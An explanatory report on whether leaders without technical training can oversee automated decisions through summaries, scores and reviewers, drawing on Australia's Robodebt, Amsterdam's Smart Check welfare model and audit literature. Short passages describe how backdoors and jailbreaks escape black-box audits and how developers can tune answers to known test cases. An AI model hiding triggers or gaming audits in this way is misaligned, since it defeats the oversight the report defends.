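# Can leaders without technical training oversee AI decisions without auditing the code?

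## What is being overseen, and what an overseer can be shown

Governments, companies and courts use software to make or prepare many decisions about people, such as who owes the state money or which job applicant gets an interview. The ministers, directors, judges and chief executives who answer for those decisions can rarely read the software. A *non-technical leader* is someone who has authority over a system and is responsible for it but cannot evaluate its code or model directly. The question is whether such leaders can oversee automated decisions through plain summaries, scores and named reviewers, or whether somebody must inspect the *implementation*, meaning the code, trained model, data processing and settings that produce the decisions. The answer depends largely on the kind of fault an overseer is trying to catch, as one Australian programme shows.

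Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering overpaid social security benefits. Australia's Department of Human Services piloted it in 2015, put it fully online in 2016 and ran it in various forms for four years. It involved no machine learning. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later described how it worked in an overview that appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The system compared the yearly pay an employer had reported to the tax office with what the benefit recipient had declared, and asked the recipient to explain any difference. If the recipient gave no explanation or agreed that the yearly figure was right, the system spread the pay evenly over the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It counted an overpayment for any fortnight in which the averaged pay exceeded what the recipient could earn without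 losing benefit. The law, however, based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, earning A$26,000 for the year. She then spends 13 fortnights without pay, claiming benefits and truthfully declaring no income. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The average also understates her pay by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but that doesn't offset the error because she claimed no benefits then. Her debt would be 13 times the amount by which A$1,000 of fortnightly pay should have reduced her benefit.

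Many people on benefits had a year like hers. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, about 500,000 people came onto Newstart, the main unemployment payment, during 2015–16, and 325,000 left it. In 2014, before launch, the department also tested the method by comparing averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small, but officials should explain a result like that before sending anyone a bill.

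The ministers on Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015 after reading a proposal from which officials had removed the reference to averaging. The royal commission found that the proposal disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacles to it, although the Department of Social Services had advised that the planned use was unlawful; the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces the finding. Ministers instead received an assurance that officials would not change how they assessed income. Scott Morrison, who put the proposal forward, had earlier signed a minute warning that the law would have to change. In the royal commission's view, he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the warning was gone. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred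 to it. It found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, one for misleading another department during the drafting of the Cabinet submission and one for misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against federal agencies. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

One honest sentence explaining that the scheme divided yearly pay by 26 would have exposed this fault without a code audit. A programmer checking the code would have found that the division worked. The Ombudsman also missed the fault in 2017, when he examined the scheme's business rules, the written logic behind the software, and concluded that they captured the legal requirements accurately. Officials had given him a false account of their own legal advice. Ministers then cited his report against their critics, and the government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people.

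### Four places where a fault can sit

Averaging was a fault in the *rule or purpose*, because the system did what its designers wanted and what they wanted was wrong. A fault in the *data* can produce the same bad debt. A news report in the AI Incident Database distinguishes between an employer giving the tax office the wrong dates and an employee earning more in some weeks than in others. Accurate dates would have prevented the bad debt for the woman in the example, since A$26,000 spread over her 13 working fortnights gives A$2,000 per fortnight, exactly what she earned. But they would not have helped someone on benefits whose shifts varied from one fortnight to the next.

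Robodebt's implementation also had faults. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. The designers did not intend these faults, so even an honest summary of their intentions would not have alerted ministers to them.

The remaining place is the *use* people make of the output. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records gave a compliance officer reason to open a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 such files a year, speaking to the recipient and, where necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, an unexplained mismatch became a debt. About 60% of the people in the 2015 pilots never responded to the department, and former recipients might have moved since it last wrote to them. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people,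 76% of those who had been through the online process.

Fixing a problem in one of these places leaves the others unchanged. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible in 2017, made the online system easier to use and restored a manual step before averaging. The royal commission credited him with those changes but found that he had done nothing about averaging itself or the requirement that recipients prove they owed nothing.

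### What an overseer can be shown

The table is ordered roughly by how much access the maker has to give, from least to most. A leader may still learn more from a frank summary than from a copy of the code.

| What the overseer gets | Faults it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own summary | A bad rule or purpose, if the author describes it fully | Anything the author omits or does not know |
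| Scores, such as error rates | Any fault that moves the measured result, though seldom its cause | Faults outside the test cases or the chosen measure |
| Logs and complaints | Misuse, wrong data in particular cases, errors that recur | Harm to people who never complain; cases that have not yet come up |
| Free testing of the system | Wrong outputs on any input the tester thinks to try, whether from the rule or the implementation | Rare triggers; what staff do with the output |
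| Code and model weights | Implementation faults and undisclosed rules | Whether the rule is lawful or wise; daily practice |
| Access to staff | The real purpose, known defects, shelved advice, actual use | Faults that nobody inside has noticed |

The value of a score depends on what the results are compared with. The 2014 comparison of averaged debts with manual ones was an *outcome check*, which compares a system's results with a record that the system did not produce. In early 2017, the department told the public that about 80% of its letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Neither figure established how many of the debts were correct, because the scheme's own averaging had produced many of them. A minister shown only the 80% figure would have had no information about accuracy.

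Complaints did expose the rule, but only after it had harmed people. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. By December the press was reporting many cases of demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister about the errors that averaging caused. Free testing could have exposed the rule sooner without harming anyone. A tester could have entered an invented worker with 13 paid fortnights and seen the debt appear.

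Testing of this kind has a limit with large AI models that it did not have with Robodebt. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that no sample of questions can efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the findings vary with the tester's technique. Testing from outside has also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

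Specialists call testing from outside *black-box* access, and access to the model's internals *white-box* access. The meaning of *grey-box*, the term for access between the two, is less settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but not the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses it for partial access to the internals themselves. A director who hears that an assessor had "grey-box access" should therefore ask what the assessor had access to. Legal authority does not guarantee good access either. In *AI Forensics*, the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after the incident and needs the maker's cooperation to see anything more.

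Talking to staff takes no technical skill, but outside assessors of advanced AI seem to have done very little of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a single staff interview among the known forms of deeper access. At Robodebt, leaders could have learned of the problem by asking staff. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, and the royal commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

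### Written rules and learned weights

A programmer could point to the line of code that carried out Robodebt's averaging, but a trained model may contain no such line because its behaviour lies in its *weights*, long lists of numbers that a program multiplies and adds. The model's makers write that program, then run a training process that adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

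A model can have far more weights than code. One common building block, a layer, takes a list of numbers *x* and computes *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a grid of weights, *b* is a list of weights and *f* is a simple fixed function. If 1,000 numbers go in and 1,000 come out, *W* alone holds 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 weights, yet the computation takes about one line of code. A second line that repeats the step through 1,000 layers, each with its own grid, brings the total to about a billion. Reading both lines would not show whether the model treats older applicants worse than younger ones. The makers can also change the model's behaviour by retraining it, without changing the code.

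Larger models are harder to interpret. An analyst can read a model that adds up ten weighted facts about a claimant almost as easily as a written rule. Large language models, which generate text, are at the other extreme. Smith and Luka (2026) report in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* that researchers still lack reliable methods of explaining why such a model gives a particular output. An auditor with access to the weights can run experiments that outsiders cannot, but still does not have a readable rule.

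The demand to "audit the code" is ambiguous once a system has learned its behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats access to weights and access to source code as separate, and groups training data with the code. An *implementation audit*, which goes beyond outputs and documents to inspect the implementation itself, may need all three. Training also makes it harder to separate a bad rule from bad data, because a model that learns from skewed past decisions can turn the skew into its rule. The public also deals with more than the model. Smith and Luka distinguish the model from the *system* around it, which includes prompts, data sources and safeguards. An organisation that buys in a model may have little view of the weights, but it can read its own instructions to the model, which are written in plain English and may well contain a fault.

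### Approving, checking and stopping

Oversight covers at least three jobs: approving a system before use, checking single decisions, and stopping the system if necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. It distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from the slower work of monitoring results in bulk, which can lead to redesign or retraining. According to the paper, people can intervene only if they understand enough to see the need and have enough control to act.

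In Robodebt, approving the scheme, checking cases and stopping the scheme were jobs for different people, who needed different things. The Cabinet committee that approved the scheme needed the rule, the legal advice and the 2014 comparison. Compliance officers had once checked individual cases, which takes a file, time and the power to question an employer, but the scheme saved money largely by removing them. Tribunal members later did some of this checking. Several set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them, and the department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. Ministers and senior officials had the power to stop the scheme. The department paused the online system in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. Ministers did not abandon debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's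 senior legal adviser, had advised that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. It also recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, and answer to a body with the power to audit the technical side.

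Supporters of what this report calls a *transparency architecture* (not an established term) hold that non-technical leaders can oversee automated decisions through summaries, scorecards and named reviewers, without anyone inspecting the implementation. Supporters of *technical gatekeeping* think nobody should use an automated decision system until technically competent people have inspected its implementation.

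## The arguments for relying on summaries and for requiring code audits

The case for a transparency architecture rests on four premises:

1. The leader's job is to decide what a system is for, how much error of each kind to accept and when to stop it. Code does not settle any of that.
2. The system's makers can put the facts the leader needs in plain words.
3. Someone other than the author can check those words.
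4. A named person answers for them.

A summary is only as reliable as the weakest of these. With Robodebt, the summary was incomplete and the Ombudsman based its check on false information.

### Decisions buried in the code

Laws are less exact than software, often on purpose. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, concludes that people can still argue about whether a program meets the requirements of public policy even when it works perfectly. The article describes ways for an agency to prove that it applied one announced rule to everybody, but adds that this proof does not make the rule a good one. Robodebt, for example, used a wrong rule even though it averaged everyone's pay in the same way.

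The objection starts from the same exactness. A program can't be vague, so whoever writes it has to settle questions that lawmakers left open. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and a model gives each claim a score from 0 to 100. Investigators look into every claim that reaches a certain score, called the threshold. Two possible thresholds might work out like this:

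| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claimants investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 80 | 180 |
| 60 | 170 | 30 | 830 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches 50 more frauds but puts 650 more honest people under investigation, or 13 for each extra fraud. A programmer who sets the threshold at 60 has decided that this is an acceptable trade-off. The minister should make that decision, but may never find out that the programmer made it.

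Defenders of summaries can reply that the table is itself a summary, and that nobody needs to read code to choose between its rows. That works for thresholds, which engineers know they are setting, but less well for choices that nobody noticed making. If the model learned from past cases, somebody decided whether "fraud" in those cases meant a conviction or an investigator's suspicion. Somebody also decided what the program does when a claimant leaves a box blank. A minister can ask for a list of every cut-off, default and definition, with the name of the person who chose each, but whoever writes it can include only the choices they know about. An engineer who went through the code and training data would have a fair chance of finding the others.

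### What plain words can cost

Putting facts in plain words may also change the facts. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders can end up acting on worse reasons. He starts from a 2002 lecture in which Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, warned that people massage the truth when they know that everything they write will become public. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further than the paperwork. His argument runs as follows:

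1. Public transparency demands that experts justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts have no access to many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. The demand therefore puts pressure on experts to offer reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. That pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and what they say about it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the real reasons are inaccessible to people without training, and Nguyen gives two grounds for it. First, judging a computer model of the climate takes training even when its developers have written out every step. Second, some expertise never becomes explicit. For example, a good paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby is ill, without working through a list of rules.

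Nguyen illustrates the distortion with the National Endowment for the Arts, a US funding agency. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported sold too few tickets. Officials facing that criticism could keep choosing plays as before and put invented reasons on the record, which Nguyen calls *deception*. They could rule out plays with poor sales and choose the best of the rest on artistic merit, which he calls *limitation*. Or they could start choosing plays for their sales, which he calls *guidance* and considers the most intrusive of the three. Nguyen cites research that found something like guidance at American law schools. Administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most seemed to have adopted the rankings as their main goal.

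A bad measure can make success look like failure. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by their arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty also reduces trafficking, but a country that did this would have fewer traffickers to convict, so its efforts would look worse.

A software team could go wrong in a similar way if the board sees one accuracy figure each quarter, because the team then has a reason to improve that figure and neglect whatever it leaves out. Nguyen's cases come from charities, arts funding, universities and government, and he picked them to show transparency at its most intrusive, so they don't establish how often this happens to engineers.

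Nguyen's argument is also weaker against summaries for leaders than against reports for the general public. The public lacks expertise and time, whereas a minister can set aside an afternoon and ask follow-up questions. She also mostly needs to know what the system does and how often it is wrong, which is easier to explain than an engineer's reasons for each design choice. Dividing by 26, for example, involved no tacit knowledge. His worry applies more to judgements such as whether the test cases resemble the real ones. An experienced engineer may sense a problem there before she can prove it, and may keep quiet if she has to give a tidy justification.

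Nguyen still accepts intrusive scrutiny where the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect corruption, and he grants that simple numbers have exposed biases that experts' intuitions had protected. He prefers occasional inspections by experts to constant reporting, which is fairly close to a specialist audit. But he acknowledges that the closer inspectors are to the people they inspect, the less reason outsiders have to trust them.

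Leaders would still need summaries even if they learned to code. Nguyen points out that a scientist who becomes a chief executive may understand the company's research but lack the time to evaluate it.

### Choosing whom to believe

Suppose a vendor's engineer tells a director that a hiring system is sound, and an outside critic tells her that it isn't. She doesn't know enough to tell who is right. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether someone in her position can ever have good grounds for believing one expert over the other. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the two experts' credentials and other appraisals of them, their interests, and their track records.

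Arguments are of limited help to a novice, because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth she cannot assess. She can still watch how the two sides respond to each other. If the critic answers every point the engineer makes and the engineer never answers the critic, that is some evidence that the critic knows more, but it is weak because a practised debater can give the same impression.

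Counting heads is risky for a different reason. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them add nothing to his word. The same reasoning applies to assessors. Write *S* for "the system is sound", *A*₁ for "the first assessor approves it" and *A*₂ for "the second assessor approves it". Once the first assessor has approved, the second approval multiplies the odds that the system is sound by

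P(*A*₂ | *A*₁ and *S*) / P(*A*₂ | *A*₁ and not *S*).

Suppose the director starts at even odds that a system is sound, and each assessor is twice as likely to approve a sound system as an unsound one. The first approval raises the odds to 2 to 1. If the second assessor ran his own tests, his approval raises them to 4 to 1. If he copied the first assessor's conclusion, he would have approved whether or not the system was sound, so the odds stay at 2 to 1. Approvals from three consultancies that all relied on the vendor's test results should therefore count for little more than one approval.

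Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to ask who chose and pays an assessor, though it does not prove that the companies' researchers distorted their findings, because companies may have paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

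Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A novice can therefore recognise an astronomer's expertise without sharing it, by checking whether her predictions come true. An outcome check likewise lets a leader judge a model without its makers' expertise, provided that the truth eventually comes out, but often it doesn't. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

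Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A juror can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses, and a layperson may need some of the knowledge she lacks to judge whether two experts are independent. He does offer a way to extend trust, since experts with proven records can train and vouch for others. AI auditing had not reached that stage when Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found no widely adopted norms for conducting an audit. That left a director with little basis for judging an auditor's credentials.

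Checks can also become a formality. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organisations learn to produce paperwork that will satisfy auditors. An audit can then reassure people even though nobody has examined the work. This is a serious objection to relying on checked summaries, but it also applies to code audits, since a certificate that an engineer inspected the code can be just as meaningless. A leader can ask either kind of auditor what finding would have made them withhold approval, and when they last withheld it.

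The premise that a named person answers for the summary is the easiest to satisfy on paper, but an organisation can make someone take the blame without giving her control over the system. Naming someone helps only if that person could have found the fault and had the power to act on it.

### Why supporters of code audits distrust descriptions

The case for technical gatekeeping begins with the fact that, as Kroll and colleagues write, "the code both describes and causes the computer's behavior when it runs". A manual or a board paper can only describe that behavior, and when the description is wrong, the code still determines what happens to people. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a radiation machine that hospitals used on patients after the manufacturer's claims had won it approval. A subtle bug allowed it to deliver unsafe doses, and six accidents followed, in which three people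 died.

Supporters of audits add that testing can't make up for a wrong description, because testers see only the cases they try. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. In a system that makes a million decisions a year, that fault would harm about 100 people annually.

Testing every possible case is usually impossible. A form with 60 yes-or-no questions has 2⁶⁰ possible sets of answers, more than a billion billion, and a computer testing a million of them every second would need over 36,000 years. Someone reading the code might take only a minute to find a fault such as a line that rejects applicants born on 29 February. Reading the code also makes testing more efficient. If the code treats all incomes below a certain level alike, one test below that level can cover them all.

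Casper and colleagues make the corresponding argument for AI models. Besides black-box and white-box access, they distinguish *outside-the-box* access, by which they mean information about how the makers built and deployed the system, including source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They see several weaknesses in an audit that has black-box access alone:

- Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they can miss *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards, as well as backdoors.
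- Auditors can't examine the parts separately. If a filter blocks harmful answers, they can't tell how the model would behave without it.
- Results can mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can correct the answers on the test cases alone.
- Explanations of a decision that rely only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

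With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a tiny change to each part of an input would alter the output, then follow the changes that push the model towards failure. She can also train the model a little further to see whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show. Outside-the-box access lets her trace a fault to the data or to the developers' decisions. Casper and colleagues say an auditor can run any analysis she likes on a model through a controlled connection without being able to copy it, in reply to the objection companies may raise that access would expose valuable secrets. They also criticise as unsubstantiated Google's claim, made while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs.

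*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box testing and calls it the minimum that an informative audit needs. An auditor can easily question an AI system repeatedly, needs no theory of its inner workings, and gets results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. Those results hold only if she tests the version the public will use, and they cover only the inputs she tried. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, so it does not really contradict Casper and colleagues. A leader could accept both positions by requiring black-box tests for every system and adding deeper access where a rare failure would do serious harm. Casper and colleagues show what each kind of access makes possible, but they don't measure how many real faults black-box audits have missed, so the size of the benefit of deeper access remains uncertain.

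### What an inspector can miss

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Their best-known example of why disclosure can be insufficient is Heartbleed, a flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in public code, but the project's reviewers missed it and it went unnoticed for two years. The best commercial tools for finding that kind of error missed it too. Deliberate flaws can be even harder to find. An annual contest invites people to write code that miscounts votes or skims money from transactions but looks harmless to other programmers.

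Code audits have other limits, even when the auditor understands the code perfectly. The same line can do different things depending on the version of other software installed alongside it. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time the auditor finishes. And the rule a trained model applies is in its weights, not in its source code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that efforts to make AI transparent have shifted away from disclosing source code and data.

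The inspector also has to know that the organisation used the code she read. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lottery, such as the US State Department's lottery for immigrant visas. An official could publish the full program, run it in private until his friends won, and announce that result. The published code would be genuine and the winners would look random.

They also object that tax cheats could exploit a published list of warning signs, and that training data may contain private medical or financial records. These are good reasons not to publish a system, but they don't rule out a confidential inspection, which is all that technical gatekeeping requires. Heartbleed and the lottery are harder for supporters of gatekeeping to answer, because a confidential inspector could be fooled in the same way.

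Some checks don't require an audit of the code, because computer scientists can prove some things about a program without revealing it. With a *cryptographic commitment*, before an agency decides any cases, it publishes a string of characters calculated from its secret rule. The string does not reveal the rule, but if the agency later shows a court a different rule, the string won't match. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the agency can convince an outsider that a particular decision followed from the committed rule without revealing the rule. Combined with a source of random numbers that officials can't control, these tools would stop the lottery official from rerunning the draw. They would not have stopped Robodebt, because it did apply its rule. An agency also has to build them in from the start, and a minister has to rely on a specialist to tell her that the proof is sound.

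In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argued that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. For example, a correctly written program can learn to favour men from managers' past promotions. Finding out whether it has requires comparing its results for men and women, even if someone has already inspected the code.

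#### Rice's theorem

Critics of code audits can also cite Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The theorem applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose a tool could examine any program and determine whether it will ever refuse an eligible claimant. For any program *P*, one could write a new program that runs *P* and then refuses an eligible claimant. The new program would reach that refusal only if *P* finishes, so the tool's result would reveal whether *P* finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist.

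Although the theorem rules out a universal checker, it is still possible to prove that one particular program never refuses an eligible claimant. Kroll and colleagues stress that such proofs are much easier when the designers plan for them. The aviation industry has used them to ensure that guidance software does not crash. Leaders should therefore decide what a program must never do before anyone writes it, and ask its makers how they will prove that it doesn't.

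A non-technical leader can also refuse a system that nobody can explain. Kroll and colleagues observe that deploying such a system when an interpretable one could have done the job is a design decision. Kroll's later article, *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), disputes the idea that software must make the logic of important decisions a mystery. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of reliable methods for explaining individual outputs of the largest AI models. But an agency choosing software to rank benefit claims often has a simpler alternative, and the person in charge can insist on seeing how much less accurate it would be.

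### An earlier quarrel, over leaded petrol

American judges argued about much the same question in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and a manufacturer of lead additives challenged the order in a federal appeals court. The case depended on a large body of disputed medical evidence about whether lead from car exhausts endangered health. The court upheld the order, but two judges in the majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how closely judges without scientific training should examine the science.

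Bazelon thought that judges without scientific training should not try to assess the technical merits of an agency's decision. He thought they would do more good by making the agency follow a procedure that exposed its reasoning to scientists and the public. Leventhal replied that Congress had told the courts to decide whether agencies acted reasonably, and that judges could not do this without looking at the substance. He thought judges had to learn enough of the technical background to follow the agency's reasoning, but should not use it to decide the scientific questions themselves.

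Bazelon's position is close to the case for summaries and has the same weakness. A procedure exposes errors only if someone who can recognise them sees the evidence and has a reason to speak up. In *Ethyl*, the manufacturer had a strong incentive to hire scientists to look for mistakes. When the Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt, nobody in the room had the role of looking for mistakes, and the people who would receive the debts did not know about the proposal. Leventhal's position is more demanding. He wanted judges to know enough to recognise an incoherent explanation, though he did not want them to repeat the experiments.

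Both judges' views require that somebody competent can examine the evidence, but neither requires a minister to read code. A minister who has never written a program can put a clause in the contract that lets an engineer of her choosing examine the code, the model, the data and the version in use, and report to her in words she understands. She can then send the engineer in if she doubts the vendor's summary. Without that clause, even a minister who used to be a programmer has to take the vendor's word for it.

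## Published scores: Amsterdam's welfare model and New York's hiring law

A *scorecard* reports measured results against stated criteria, so a leader can judge a system by its effects before anyone reads the code. Amsterdam's elected officials relied on one in 2023 when they ended a welfare algorithm that the city had spent years building. That same year, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to publish scores for their hiring software, but few appear to have done so. Unlike in Amsterdam, nobody in New York had to decide whether the results were good enough.

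### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to the city's investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy.

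In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's initial review. Officials wanted it to send fewer people to investigators and to find errors in a larger share of those it sent. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year. They also wanted to avoid repeating a recent national scandal. News had emerged in 2019 that the national government was using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. National officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

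Amsterdam gave its code, documents and several versions of the model to a team of journalists from three newsrooms. Lighthouse Reports published their technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. MIT Technology Review published the story behind it, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch newspaper Trouw also published the story, as *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

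Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an analyst can see how much each one raised or lowered the result. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56 for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

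The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could pick up any bias in those investigations.

### Four ways to measure the same unfairness

The team wanted to know whether Smart Check treated different groups equally, which can be measured in many ways. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's original model, comparing applicants with Dutch nationality to those without it.

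| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Of the people who don't need investigating, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
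| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share don't need investigating? | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, including 137 who did not need investigating. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, including 177 who did not need investigating. Non-Dutch applicants could therefore rightly complain that they were more likely to face an unnecessary investigation, and Dutch applicants could rightly complain that a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake.

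The measures conflict because the groups differed in how many applications needed investigating. The percentages in the table imply that this was true of about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch ones. Call that proportion *b*. Let *h* be the share of those applications that the model catches, and *d* the false discovery rate. The model then rightly flags *bh* of the group. Since a fraction *d* of all its flags are wrong and 1 − *d* are right, the share of the group that it wrongly flags is

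*bh* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

For Dutch applicants this gives 0.47 × 0.444 × 0.396 / 0.604, or 13.7%, as in the table. If the model were equally good at catching bad applications in both groups, and its flags were equally reliable, *h* and *d* would be the same for both, but the group with the larger *b* would still get more wrongful flags. To even those out, the model would have to miss more of that group's bad applications or flag the other group less reliably.

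The arithmetic rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The value of *b* is also uncertain, because it depends on investigators' judgements. If they were harsher on non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% is itself bias.

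The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should bear more of that burden than another. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. Someone who can't program can make this choice once an analyst has set out the four questions and their answers. But Amsterdam's elected city council had no part in it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, learned of the project in March 2023, years after work had begun, and felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. She thought that what counts as bias was a political question that officials had left buried under their protocols.

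### Good in testing, worse in use

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the original model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

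That same month the city issued a guide for its staff, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which attributes many cases of bias to a model's use of sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check was biased even though it used neither gender nor nationality, so a leader who had seen only its list of 15 inputs might well have thought it safe.

The analysts also checked the caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

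To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had needed investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and faulty applications. When the team repeated the test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

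| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model, in testing | Reweighted model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex more often wrongly flagged | Women | Men | Men | Women |

Reweighting had drawbacks that the city's own tests did not pick up. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and everybody else. The city had not measured the second gap because its bias analysis left out whether applicants had children. The journalists included this in their analysis and found the gap.

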